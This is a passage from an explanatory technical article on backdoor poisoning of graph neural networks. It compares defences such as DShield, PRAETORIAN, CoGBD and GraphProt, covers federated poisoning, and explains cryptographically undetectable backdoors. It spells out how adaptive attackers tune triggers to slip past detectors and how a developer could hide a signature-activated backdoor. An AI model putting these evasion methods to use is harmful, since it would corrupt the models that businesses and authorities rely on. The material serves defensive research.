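It can't explain the results on OGB-arxiv, where all three teams poisoned 565 nodes. In the new test on that dataset, three edges connected each DPGBA trigger to its host, and all three disappear together in only one run out of eight. GTA's triggers connected to the host through a single node, which should suit RIGBD best, yet the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. The cause may be how the researchers implemented or tuned the defence. A business should test RIGBD against simulated attacks on its own data before relying on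 the original figures.

### Comparing the model with one that never saw the labels

RIGBD depends on false labels and trigger edges, but a clean-label attack may have neither, as some change only the hosts' features. In *DShield*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, Yu, Ma and colleagues look for two signs of poison, one for attacks that use false labels and one for clean-label attacks.

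For dirty-label attacks, the defender trains two models on the suspect graph. The first learns from the labels and picks up the backdoor. The second is self-supervised and learns only from features and edges, mainly through contrastive learning. The false label draws a poisoned host towards the target class in the first model, but the second doesn't use labels, so there the host stays apart from that class. Yu and colleagues call this semantic drift.

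For every pair of nodes with the same label, DShield measures the distance between them in both models and keeps the excess:

$$D_s = \max\big(D_{\text{self-supervised}} - D_{\text{backdoored}},\; 0\big)$$

A fake account labelled "genuine" might lie 9 units from a genuine account in the self-supervised model and 2 units from it in the backdoored one, a discrepancy of 7. Two genuine accounts might lie 3 units apart in the self-supervised model and 2 in the backdoored one, a discrepancy of 1.

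Clean-label hosts have true labels, so they don't drift this way. Their sign is attribute over-emphasis, meaning that the backdoored model relies heavily on the features the attacker altered. DShield uses gradients to find the features that push each node towards its label, compresses these into a few numbers, and measures the distances between nodes again. Poisoned hosts depend on similar features, so they end up close together and away from the rest of their class.

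DShield merges the two sets of distances and, for each label, looks for a cluster containing more than half of that label's nodes. Nodes outside the cluster become suspects, so the defence assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of any class. Clean classes also contain unusual nodes, so a further step looks for labels whose suspects stand out far more than those of other labels. The final training penalises the model for predicting those labels for the suspects that carry them.

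DShield's search for the target label compares each label's score with the median, so, like Neural Cleanse, it has a problem when there are only two labels. DShield did work on PROTEINS, which has two classes, so the published code presumably handles this case differently.

### DShield against 21 attacks

Yu and colleagues tested twelve node-level attacks, five designed to challenge the defence further, and four on whole graphs. They used four networks and three collections of separate graphs, but ran no attack on all seven datasets. These are some of the results for a GCN, with 10 poisoned hosts on Cora and 40 on Pubmed. GCBA and PerCBA are clean-label attacks that change only features.

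| Attack | Cora: success without defence → with DShield (%) | Cora: change in accuracy (points) | Pubmed: success without defence → with DShield (%) | Pubmed: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 53.1 → 1.3 | −2.3 | 62.8 → 35.9 | −3.2 |
| GTA | 96.2 → 0.7 | −0.8 | 96.5 → 0.7 | +0.2 |
| UGBA | 97.5 → 1.3 | −0.9 | 93.3 → 2.2 | −0.5 |
| DPGBA | 96.2 → 2.7 | −6.3 | 87.4 → 0.0 | −3.6 |
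| GCBA | 81.7 → 1.1 | −3.6 | 78.9 → 1.9 | −1.1 |
| PerCBA | 84.9 → 3.4 | −1.6 | 100 → 8.1 | −1.5 |

The 35.9% for random subgraphs on Pubmed may reflect ordinary model error rather than a surviving backdoor. In the same paper, models trained on Pubmed without poison gave the target label to 38% to 40% of the nodes carrying triggers from four of the five harder attacks. A clearer failure occurred on OGB-arxiv, where GB-FGSM, an attack with a single trigger node, still succeeded 35.7% of the time, down from 82.9%. On this dataset, models trained without poison gave the target label to nodes with triggers less than 5% of the time.

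DShield reduces accuracy more than RIGBD does, and its 6.3-point drop on Cora is more than the "slight decline" the researchers describe. They attribute the loss to ordinary nodes that have edges to poisoned ones, since penalising one affects the other. Running time is a smaller concern, as DShield took about 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, or three with faster clustering software.

Three of the five harder attacks combined two existing attacks with different target classes. The other two came from an attacker who knew how DShield works. In one, the attacker trained a self-supervised model, as the defender does, and adjusted the triggers until the poisoned hosts lay close to the target class in that model. On Cora, this attack succeeded 4.4% of the time under DShield and 84.5% without a defence. On Pubmed, it succeeded 32.6% of the time under DShield and 88.7% without a defence, compared with 40.2%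 on an unpoisoned model. The researchers think the attack fails because the attacker has to finish the triggers before the defender trains, and the defender's model ends up with different parameters.

The attack still reduced accuracy, which was 7.2 points lower with DShield than without it on Cora and 6.1 points lower on Pubmed. An attacker who can't get a backdoor past the defence may still be able to make the defence reduce the model's accuracy.

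### Many trigger nodes or a few powerful ones

Yang, Tang and colleagues reason that to change a host's label, a trigger must outweigh the host's real neighbours, either with several nodes that act together or with a few very influential ones. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, gives every node two scores, one for each possibility.

The first score measures correlation inside a possible trigger. PRAETORIAN hides a node's features and has a network reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Triggers repeat similar patterns, which the network learns easily, so the score is one divided by the reconstruction error. By contrast, the outlier detector that stopped UGBA removes the nodes that are hardest to reconstruct.

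The second score measures a node's influence on its neighbours. PRAETORIAN hides node $i$'s features from a classifier trained on the suspect graph and records how far the neighbours' predictions move:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big( \text{KL}\big(y_j \,\|\, \bar y_j\big) + \text{JS}\big(y_j \,\|\, \bar y_j\big) \Big)$$

Here $y_j$ and $\bar y_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that has an upper limit and treats the two predictions symmetrically.

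Neither score is enough by itself, as the results on OGB-arxiv show:

| Attack success rate (%) | Correlation only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.03 | 48.6 | 0.03 |
| GTA | 96.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| UGBA | 0.2 | 99.1 | 0.05 |
| DPGBA | 0.02 | 92.7 | 0.0 |

GTA relies on single influential nodes, which have no other nodes to correlate with. DPGBA's trigger nodes all connect to each other, so hiding one hardly weakens the trigger.

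PRAETORIAN combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that flags more suspects, and passes them along the edges to the labelled nodes. It then checks whether the scores fall into two separate groups. If they don't, it leaves the data unchanged, whereas RIGBD always flags a suspect. If they do, it sets the cutoff at the largest gap among the top 10% of scores and ignores any label with fewer than five suspects. An attacker with four poisoned hosts would fall below that limit, though four might be too few to plant a working backdoor.

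The last step is unlearning, as in RIGBD, but it is applied to the trigger nodes as well as the hosts. Deleting both instead left an average attack success rate of 66.1%.

Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. Average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs and 67.9% for undefended models trained on poisoned ones. The one large loss was under the GTA attack on Cora, where accuracy was 76.9%, 6.7 points below that of a model trained on the clean graph. Most of that loss came from the attack, because the undefended model's accuracy was slightly lower still.

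Rival defences averaged between 35% and 62% in the same tests, but the researchers used edge pruning and outlier removal only on the training graph. A business could also clean its live inputs with them. The lack of this step may be why GTA succeeded 98.5% of the time on Cora despite outlier removal, which had stopped it completely in earlier tests.

### Attackers who know about PRAETORIAN

The most successful attempt to evade PRAETORIAN weakened both scores. Yang, Tang and colleagues limited DPGBA to one trigger node per host, so there was nothing to correlate, and used only hosts that already belonged to the target class, so removing the trigger changed little. With ten hosts on Cora, PRAETORIAN found fewer than 30% of them. But the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time, partly because the restrictions had already reduced its undefended success rate to 53.7%. Adding hosts made the attack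 easier to detect, and with 40 hosts its success rate under the defence fell to 0.4%.

In another test, the attacker added random noise to larger triggers. Reaching a success rate of 80% then took at least 80 hosts or very large triggers, and lowered accuracy by ten points or more. The researchers present this as the attacker's dilemma, because a business would probably notice such a drop. But a firm training on bought data for the first time may not know what accuracy to expect.

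An attacker with a full copy of the defence had the lowest success rate, 0.0%. But accuracy in that test was 71.6% without PRAETORIAN and 68.1% with it, far below the usual 83% or so on Cora. Even a model trained on a clean graph scored only 66.2% when the test graph contained these triggers. Cleaning the training data can't prevent this damage, since triggers in live data disrupt predictions for other nodes.

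### Triggers without a subgraph

SPEAR, a recent attack, rewrites some of the host's features without attaching anything to it, so RIGBD has no trigger edge to drop. It changes 2% of the features or five, whichever is more, which is 5 of the 128 features in OGB-arxiv and about 29 of the 1,443 in Cora. SPEAR's success rates under RIGBD ranged from 62.3% on Cora to 99.99% on Flickr.

Pan and Chen look for something that subgraph and feature triggers have in common. They define a node's feature-based homophily as the similarity between its features and the combined features of its neighbours:

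$$H(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\; \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

They argue mathematically that any effective attack makes this similarity lower, on average, for poisoned hosts than for clean nodes. Their measurements support this, but the gap varies widely between datasets. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81 and SPEAR's hosts 0.09. On Flickr, the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, so a simple similarity cut-off would be nearly useless there.

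Their defence, CoGBD, therefore trains a model to reconstruct each node in three ways. Let $x_i$ be a node's features, $m_i$ the combined features of its neighbours, and $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$ the reconstructions. The node's error is

$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2 + \alpha \|m_i - \hat m_i\|^2 + \beta \|x_i - \hat m_i\|^2$$

The third term represents homophily by comparing a node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. When Pan and Chen removed it on OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's success rate rose from 0.06% to 79.3%, while SPEAR's stayed at zero. On this dataset, the term therefore matters more against DPGBA, whose subgraphs look ordinary, than against SPEAR, the feature attack that motivated the work.

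CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, regardless of how many are poisoned. On OGB-arxiv that is about 4,100 nodes. A subgraph attack there involves 565 hosts and 1,695 trigger nodes, so at least 1,800 of the flagged nodes must be ordinary. CoGBD cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes, then unlearns the suspected hosts, using weights meant to reflect how suspicious each host is. Without these weights, accuracy was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower. The printed formula for the weights has a sign error that gives the most suspicious nodes the least weight, so anyone implementing the defence should correct it.

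The defense cut the SPEAR attack's success rate from 93–100% to zero on three of the four datasets tested and to 7.3% on Pubmed. The success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA never exceeded 2.9%. The defended model's accuracy was never more than one percentage point below the undefended model's.

In the main experiments, the attacker doesn't know about CoGBD. An attacker who did know about it could probably add its reconstruction error to the trigger's training objective, much as UGBA and DPGBA train their triggers to evade earlier filters. DShield had already reduced the success of GCBA and PerCBA, which change only features, before Pan and Chen called CoGBD the first defence to cover both subgraph and feature triggers. Neither paper from May 2026 includes DShield in its main comparison.

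### Training sets made of separate graphs

A business that classifies apps or molecules has a training set of separate graphs, and each poisoned example is an altered graph. The business can look for these fairly directly with explanation tools. It trains a model on the suspect set, uses a tool such as GNNExplainer to find the part of each graph that mattered most to the model, and runs the model on that part alone. If the model still assigns the graph's label with very little error, the graph is suspect. In the Twitter attack, for example, the model might need only the 13 trigger nodes to label an account "genuine", while it would usually need more of an honest account's network.

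XGBD, a 2023 method by Guan, Du and Liu, works this way. Yu and colleagues object that many of a GNN's ordinary decisions also depend on small subgraphs. For example, a single chemical group can make a molecule mutagenic, and a filter of this kind might discard the molecules the model needs to learn this. The business also has to make an assumption about the trigger's size and compute a separate explanation for every graph. An earlier defence of this type, by Jiang and Li, also needs clean validation data.

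Yu and colleagues tested XGBD with two explanation tools, but only on single nodes. On Cora, UGBA succeeded 97.5% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with the first tool and 80.8% with the second. Results for the clean-label attacks varied widely with the tool. GCBA's success rate was 82.3% with the first and 4.6% with the second, while PerCBA's was 27.7% and 80.7%. XGBD could still perform better on whole graphs, where a trigger has no edges to other samples. The results suggest that a business should not rely on a single explanation tool.

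DShield has a version for whole graphs, which compares graph embeddings instead of node embeddings. With a tenth of the graphs poisoned, it reduced attack success rates from 97–100% to 4.3% or less on PROTEINS, a set of enzymes and MNIST digits. However, the classifiers were poor. Without the defence, those for MNIST, which has ten classes, scored only 36–38% on clean graphs. This makes it hard to tell how much accuracy a useful model would lose with the defence.

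### What a business must have

All five defences need the suspect training data, and all end with the business training a new model.

| Defence | Use of labels | Models the business trains | Access to a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD | To plant the backdoor in a test model, find the target class and retrain | Backdoored classifier, final classifier | Yes, to leave out each node's own features |
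| DShield | For everything except the self-supervised model | Self-supervised model, backdoored classifier, a model that scores the labels, final classifier | Yes, for gradients and embeddings |
| PRAETORIAN | For the influence score, grouping the suspects and retraining | Autoencoder, backdoored classifier, final classifier | Only predictions from the backdoored classifier |
| CoGBD | For the final training only | Reconstruction model, final classifier | No, apart from the models it trains itself |
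| Explanation-based detection | To train the test model and check each explanation | Backdoored classifier, final classifier | Depends on the explanation tool |

A business that buys a finished model usually lacks the first two requirements, the training data and their labels. If it receives the weights, it can inspect the parameters and continue training, but it doesn't have the poisoned samples it would need to find and unlearn. Its own clean data can't replace them, because RIGBD finds no trigger edges in a graph that contains no triggers. If the model is hosted, the business also lacks the parameters and cannot retrain the model.

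## Shielding a hosted model that the business cannot inspect

A business that uses a hosted model still controls what it sends to the supplier's server. It can make many reduced versions of a customer's graph, each missing most of the edges or nodes, and have the model label them all. It then uses the most common label. A small trigger should survive in only a minority of the reduced versions, so it should not determine the final label.

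### Voting over random samples of node pairs

Zhang and colleagues proposed a voting defence called randomized subsampling alongside their attack with a fixed subgraph. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. The defence chooses some of these pairs at random (10% by default), keeps any edge that joins a chosen pair and deletes all other edges. It repeats this to make many reduced graphs (100 by default), has the model classify each one and takes the majority label.

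The method is a certified defence, because a proof shows that small changes to a graph can't alter the result. Suppose an attacker changes $R$ pairs by adding or deleting edges. A reduced graph that contains none of these pairs could equally have come from the clean graph, so the model gives it the same label as before. The share of such reduced graphs is $q = \binom{s-R}{z} / \binom{s}{z}$. If the model gave the winning label to at least a share $\underline{p}$ of the clean graph's reduced versions, it still gives that label to at least $\underline{p} - (1-q)$ of them. The label is certain to win if this is more than half, which rearranges to

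$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - \underline{p}) \binom{s}{z}$$

The average Twitter graph in the data has 63 nodes and 1,953 node pairs, of which the defence keeps 196. If the model gives every reduced graph the same label, $\underline{p}$ is 1 and $q$ must be more than 50% for the proof to hold. With six changed pairs $q$ is 53.0%, and with seven it is 47.6%, so the proof covers at most six. A four-node trigger has six pairs, which is within that limit, but inserting the 13-node Twitter trigger changed about 38 pairs on average.

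In practice the protection is slightly weaker, because the business sees only a sample of votes. After 100 unanimous votes, it can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 93.3%, which covers five changed pairs and therefore a three-node trigger. Covering four nodes would take about 230 unanimous votes. For every Twitter graph that Zhang and colleagues tested, the proof covered only triggers smaller than 10% of the average graph size, which means six nodes at most.

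### Mixed results on Twitter

A defence can work in cases its proof does not cover. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the 13-node trigger, the vote lowered the attack's success rate on the Twitter dataset by 39 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. But with a 19-node trigger, 30% of the average graph's node count, the vote lowered the success rate by less than one point from about 90%.

Only about 2% of the reduced graphs would contain none of the 38 pairs changed by the smaller trigger, so the defence must have worked mainly because a tenth of the trigger was often too little to activate the backdoor. A larger trigger leaves more edges in each reduced graph, evidently enough to activate it.

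The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. They used reduced graphs so that the training data would resemble the model's inputs during the vote.

| Twitter, with the vote | Clean model's accuracy | Backdoored model's accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on reduced graphs | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Model trained on whole graphs | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

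Without the special training, the clean model did no better than guessing, and the attack succeeded more often than the 82% it achieved with no defence. The model had presumably learned from dense graphs and gave nearly all the sparse ones the same label. Even with the special training, the attack's success rate was 35%, compared with 24% for a clean, undefended model on inputs with the trigger.

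A business using a hosted model can't do this training itself. It could ask the supplier to do it, but an honest supplier may have no reason to agree, and a dishonest one could make the backdoor work on reduced graphs too. The business can at least run the vote on some of its own labelled graphs to see whether the accuracy is acceptable.

### GraphProt's filter and small subgraphs

GraphProt, which Yang and colleagues introduced in a 2024 preprint, needs no special training. The revised version presented at the IJCAI conference, *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), includes a proof and assumes that the defender has only the input graph and a limited number of queries.

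GraphProt first tries to remove the trigger. It divides the nodes into two clusters twice, once by their connections, using spectral clustering, and once by their features, using a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the smaller cluster as suspicious each time and deletes the nodes that fall in it both times. It then draws several subgraphs from what remains, by default five with about 20% of the nodes each, and takes a vote on their labels.

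There are three ways to draw the subgraphs. Random sampling picks nodes at random. Topology sampling groups the nodes into clusters by their connections and picks one node from each cluster. The third method uses topology sampling and also sets a random 20% of the feature columns to zero.

The subgraphs can be tiny. An average molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms, so each subgraph has three. If five of the 16 atoms belong to a trigger and the filter removes none of them, a random sample of three contains two or more trigger atoms 21% of the time. A majority of the five samples contain that many for only 7% of molecules. A backdoor that needs at least two connected trigger atoms will therefore rarely control the majority vote. Topology sampling should work even better, because a densely connected trigger is likely to fall into one cluster and supply only one atom per subgraph.

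An attacker who knew about GraphProt could design a trigger in which any single atom's features would activate the backdoor. At least one trigger atom appears in 71% of random three-atom samples, so the attacker would win the vote for about 84% of molecules. The researchers acknowledge uncertainty about how well GraphProt would withstand attackers who adapt to it, and offer the proof as an answer.

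Small subgraphs also contain little information about a clean graph. Three atoms chosen at random from a molecule often have no bonds between them, so the model has to rely mostly on their types. That seems to be enough for the AIDS dataset, where accuracy stayed around 90%, but a model that always chose the larger class would score about 80%. GraphProt may avoid the collapse seen on Twitter because a random set of nodes is, on average, about as dense as the whole graph, whereas keeping 10% of the node pairs makes a graph ten times sparser.

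### Results by attack and dataset

The main tests used GTA, Motif-Backdoor and the fixed-subgraph attack, all with five-node triggers. The table gives the attack success rates for a GCN without a defence and with topology sampling. The figure in brackets is the success rate of the same kind of trigger on a clean model.

| Attack success rate (%) | GTA | Fixed subgraph | Motif | Loss of accuracy in the three tests (points) |
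|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.8 → 14.2 (16.5) | 59.2 → 10.0 (7.4) | 96.5 → 17.8 (8.7) | 1.9, 3.8, 1.9 |
| ENZYMES | 97.1 → 14.3 (20.4) | 74.2 → 9.4 (5.2) | 82.4 → 15.4 (6.4) | 2.8, 4.9, 3.6 |
| DHFR | 100 → 17.6 (15.3) | 79.2 → 14.5 (2.5) | 93.4 → 14.1 (14.5) | 2.9, 1.2, 1.7 |
| NCI1 | 99.5 → 15.2 (9.4) | 66.7 → 10.7 (9.3) | 94.8 → 13.5 (8.1) | 2.7, 2.6, 2.4 |
| PROTEINS | 74.4 → 11.2 (21.4) | 73.4 → 12.5 (4.2) | 87.8 → 12.1 (3.9) | 3.6, 3.4, 2.5 |
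| COLLAB | 94.4 → 17.4 (10.3) | 82.4 → 14.5 (8.1) | 83.6 → 17.3 (7.5) | 5.1, 5.0, 3.8 |

Against GTA, the defended model did about as well as a clean one. Against the other two attacks, the success rate was still nearly twice the clean model's on average, so the vote did not remove all of the backdoor's effect. GTA's success rate under the same defence was between 12% and 21% on GraphSAGE and GAT.

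GTA's original experiments did not show how often its triggers fool an unaltered model. In these tests, they did so 9% to 21% of the time (the figures in brackets), so most of GTA's success here came from the backdoor.

GraphProt compares well with defences that need more access. With its topology sampling, GTA's average success rate on the GCN was 15.0%. The rate was 22.7% with GNNSecurer, which uses the model's internals to identify poisoned graphs, and 28.5% with fine-pruning, which removes some of the model's weights and retrains the rest.

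In the preprint, Yang and colleagues claim an average reduction in attack success of 86.48%. The relative reduction in their tables is about 83% if the business always uses topology sampling, and about 85% if it picks the best of the three methods for each dataset and attack. Adding feature masking to topology sampling cut GTA's success on AIDS to 5.8% in the revised results, but worked less well than topology sampling alone on PROTEINS. A business that has never seen the trigger would have trouble choosing between the methods.

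Larger triggers also weaken this defence. On the AIDS dataset, the attack's success rate rose sharply under all three methods once the trigger reached about eight nodes, half the number in an average molecule.

### The proof covers a slower version

The proof in *GraphProt* applies only to random sampling, which was the weakest of the three sampling methods against the fixed-subgraph and motif triggers on most datasets. In topology sampling, the trigger can influence how the clusters form, so changing a few nodes might affect every subgraph. The proof also assumes that subgraphs are drawn from the submitted graph, but the full method draws them from the filtered graph, and a trigger could change which clean nodes the filter deletes.

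The argument is otherwise similar to the one for node pairs. If a trigger alters $r$ of a graph's $n$ nodes, a sample of $k$ nodes drawn with replacement includes none of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^k$. For a 16-atom molecule and samples of three, this probability is 54% when $r$ is 3 and 42% when $r$ is 4. Even a unanimous vote could therefore guarantee the label only against triggers of up to three nodes, while the attacks in the experiments used five.

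The proof by Zhang and colleagues concerns edges in a graph of fixed size and does not cover new nodes or altered features. A separate theorem covers triggers attached as new nodes.

A guarantee also takes far more queries than the main experiments used. Five unanimous votes show, with 99.9% confidence, only that the model would give the same label to at least 25% of the possible subgraphs. Lowering the confidence to 95% raises that figure to 55%, which is still too low to guarantee the label against a single altered node. For the certified results, the researchers drew 1,000 subgraphs from each graph. A business that pays for each query might accept five times the usual cost for every customer, but probably not a thousand times.

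With 1,000 subgraphs, GraphProt could certify correct answers for 36.0% of clean graphs in AIDS and 24.1% in NCI1. A clean GCN's ordinary accuracy on these datasets is 92.4% and 67.5%. For graphs containing GTA triggers, the researchers report accuracy of 56.4% and 40.3%. The AIDS figure is surprisingly low because the dataset has two classes, so an attack success rate of about 20% should leave about 80% of the answers correct. The 56.4% may count only graphs that also met the condition in the proof.

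### Letting another company run the shield

In their preprint, Yang and colleagues propose that a separate company run GraphProt as a service. The company would receive each customer's graph, query the model and return the result of the vote. They have in mind businesses with limited resources, and a model owner who wants to keep the model's details secret even from the defender. GraphProt suits this arrangement because the company needs neither the model's weights nor any training data.

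But the business would then depend on another outside company, which would see every customer's graph and decide every final label. A dishonest employee there could change a decision without a trigger. An accuracy test before signing the contract would not reveal this if the employee altered only a few decisions.

GraphProt is also simple enough for many businesses to run themselves. It needs two standard clustering methods, a random sampler and five queries per graph, but no GPU if the supplier hosts the model. A business without the staff for this could hire a shielding company, also send a random selection of graphs directly to the supplier, and investigate any differences between the two sets of answers. Some differences would be normal because the vote lowers accuracy by a few points, so one disagreement would not prove anything. The 2025 version keeps the limits on the defender's access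 but drops the idea of a separate defence company.

### Partners who poison a shared model

In federated training, a dishonest partner can plant a backdoor in the model that all the partners share. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a selection of partners and averages the versions they send back:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i \in C_t} \theta_t^i$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of partners selected in round $t$, and $\theta_t^i$ is partner $i$'s version of the model. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of several financial institutions that want to detect unusual customers without showing each other their records.

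The Opt-GDBA attack assumes that one partner in five is dishonest and poisons half of its graphs. Each dishonest partner trains a generator that scores a graph's nodes by their connections and features, places a trigger on the most important nodes, and designs the trigger's edges and features. The triggers differ between partners, and the attackers combine them into one complete subgraph once the model is in use. No partner has trained on the combined trigger, but it worked better than any single partner's trigger.

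The researchers compared Opt-GDBA with two attacks that Xu, Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. Both attacks put random subgraphs in random places. In one, the dishonest partners share a trigger, and in the other, each partner has its own.

| | Accuracy without attack → with Opt-GDBA (%) | Success, shared random trigger (%) | Success, separate random triggers (%) | Success, Opt-GDBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
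| Bitcoin | 73 → 72 | 57 | 63 | 99 |
| MUTAG | 74 → 72 | 48 | 52 | 95 |
| PROTEINS | 73 → 72 | 33 | 51 | 90 |
| DD (proteins) | 73 → 72 | 33 | 40 | 86 |
| COLLAB | 75 → 73 | 37 | 54 | 86 |
| RDT-M5K (Reddit threads) | 53 → 52 | 40 | 57 | 90 |

The researchers say they inserted triggers into all the test graphs. If that includes graphs already in the target class, the reported success rates are inflated. About half of the Bitcoin graphs in the 2020 experiments belonged to the target class. If the split is similar here, the 57% for a shared random trigger could consist mostly of predictions the model would have made without the trigger. Opt-GDBA's 99% is too high to explain this way.

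Another 200 rounds of training on clean graphs usually did little to remove the backdoor. With four-node triggers and the default share of dishonest partners, the attack's success rate on Bitcoin fell only from 99% to 95%. The extra training worked better with five-node triggers and 30% dishonest partners, reducing the success rate on RDT-M5K from 92% to 60%.

Partners may also hold different information about the same customers. In an example from *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a bank has transaction records and credit labels, a social platform has the links between people, and a shop has records of what they buy. Each partner processes its own data and sends the results to the bank, which makes the prediction and sends back gradients that the partners use to adjust their models.

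A dishonest partner without access to the labels can use these gradients to plant a backdoor. It needs to know only four customers in the target class. It adds a trigger pattern to the features of these customers and their neighbours, and uses the gradients to make the pattern push predictions more strongly towards that class. If the backdoor weakens from one round to the next, the partner goes back to its previous model and trigger.

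Reported success rates are nearly 100% on three citation networks. The partner also supplies data for every later prediction, so it can insert the trigger without an accomplice among the customers.

### Dividing a graph by hash

To defend against attacks like Opt-GDBA, Yang, Li and colleagues divide each input graph into $T$ subgraphs without any randomness. A hash of each node's identifier assigns the node's features to one of $T$ groups, and a hash of the identifiers of an edge's two endpoints assigns the edge to a group. Each subgraph contains all the nodes but only its own group's edges and features, with the missing features set to zero. The model labels each subgraph, and a majority vote determines the label of the whole graph.

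Changing one edge or one node's features affects only one subgraph, so $m$ changes can alter at most $m$ votes. If the winning label $y$ has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $T_z$, the result can't change as long as

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y < z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Ties go to the label with the lower number, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}(y < z)$ is 1 if the winner would also win a tie and 0 otherwise. A complete four-node trigger can change six edges and the features of four nodes, ten changes in all. With 30 subgraphs, a vote of 26 to 4 is enough to rule out any effect from it. Ruling out an effect from the 13-node Twitter trigger, which changes about 38 edges and 13 features, would require at least 103 subgraphs and a unanimous vote.

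Unlike the two proofs based on sampling, this one has no margin of statistical error, and it covers changes to edges and features together. It needs only $T$ queries. But it counts changes to existing nodes and edges, so attacks that add nodes seem to fall outside the proof, because a newly attached node would appear in every subgraph, even if most of them included it without features.

The attacker also must not be able to choose the identifiers. Someone who submits a file and can number its nodes freely could try different numberings until the vote gave the result they wanted. Account numbers issued by a bank wouldn't have this weakness.

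On Bitcoin, the defence certified correct answers against any 13 changes for 44% of clean graphs when it used 30 subgraphs, and for 58% when it used 50. Ordinary accuracy was 73%. The gap between certified and ordinary accuracy was much larger on MUTAG and PROTEINS, because the model had trained on whole graphs and mislabelled too many of the subgraphs.

Training the model further on subgraphs made by the honest partners improved certified accuracy on Bitcoin, MUTAG and PROTEINS and lowered it on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K, whose graphs are larger or denser. Partners in a joint project can try the extra training and keep whichever model works better, but the customer of a hosted model has to take what the supplier offers.

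The defence also stopped every successful Opt-GDBA input that the researchers tested. They call this a certified attack success rate of zero, but the underlying theorem shows only that an input fails if the target label loses the vote. The rate therefore applies to the tested inputs and doesn't guarantee that the defence would stop other triggers. The result is still plausible, since the six edges of a four-node trigger would be scattered over 30 subgraphs.

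### A stable answer can be wrong

All three proofs guarantee that a label will stay the same after a small enough change. If the model misclassifies the clean graph, the guarantee applies to the wrong label. The clean Twitter model was wrong about 29% of the time even with the right training, and some of those wrong answers could have met the condition for a certificate.

The business never sees the clean graph, only the one the customer submits. If the vote on that graph is certified for up to six changed pairs, undoing any six changes would not alter the label, so a trigger that small can't be the reason for it. A larger trigger can be, and it may even produce a clear majority for the attacker's label. That majority could also be certified, so a one-sided vote is not evidence that the input is clean.

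The proofs also assume that the model treats every query separately. This is reasonable if the business runs the model itself, but a dishonest supplier that controls the server could notice several parts of one graph arriving together, look for the trigger across all of them, and return the target label each time. If the business can wait for the answer, it could make this harder by sending the parts at different times, mixed with parts of other customers' graphs.

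## A model from a hired developer and what inspection can prove

A business that receives a finished model can examine every weight, unlike the customer of a hosted model. Even so, a developer can plant backdoors that no practical inspection would find.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that hires a company called Eve to build a model for screening tax returns. Auditors examine the returns that the model flags, and the authority automatically approves the rest. The model is 90% accurate, so it passes an ordinary acceptance test. But Eve also sells tax evaders advice on which small edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", will guarantee approval. Finding the right edit takes a secret key that only Eve has. Eve could also build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass unedited.

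*GRAFT* (2026) assumes that users who outsource the training of GNNs for checking chip designs rely on the same kind of accuracy test.

### A signature hidden in the input

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They proved separately that such backdoors are possible when inspectors have only black-box access and when inspectors can read the whole model.

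The black-box proof uses digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The developer treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, then adds a signature checker to the classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an inspector who submits test inputs will practically never set off the backdoor. The proof works for any classifier, including a GNN. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

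A graph of payments can hold a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so a fraudster who controlled 128 payments could store four bits in each amount without changing any of them by more than 15 cents. The checker would have to read the payments in a fixed order, but a GNN pools its nodes in no particular order, so the checker would probably need extra layers or separate code. The researchers did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the model, so that person might find it, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

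Further training might not remove the checker either. The researchers prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. A business that tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The proof for inspectors with full access covers much simpler models. One is a network with random Fourier features, which has a single hidden layer and computes

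$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

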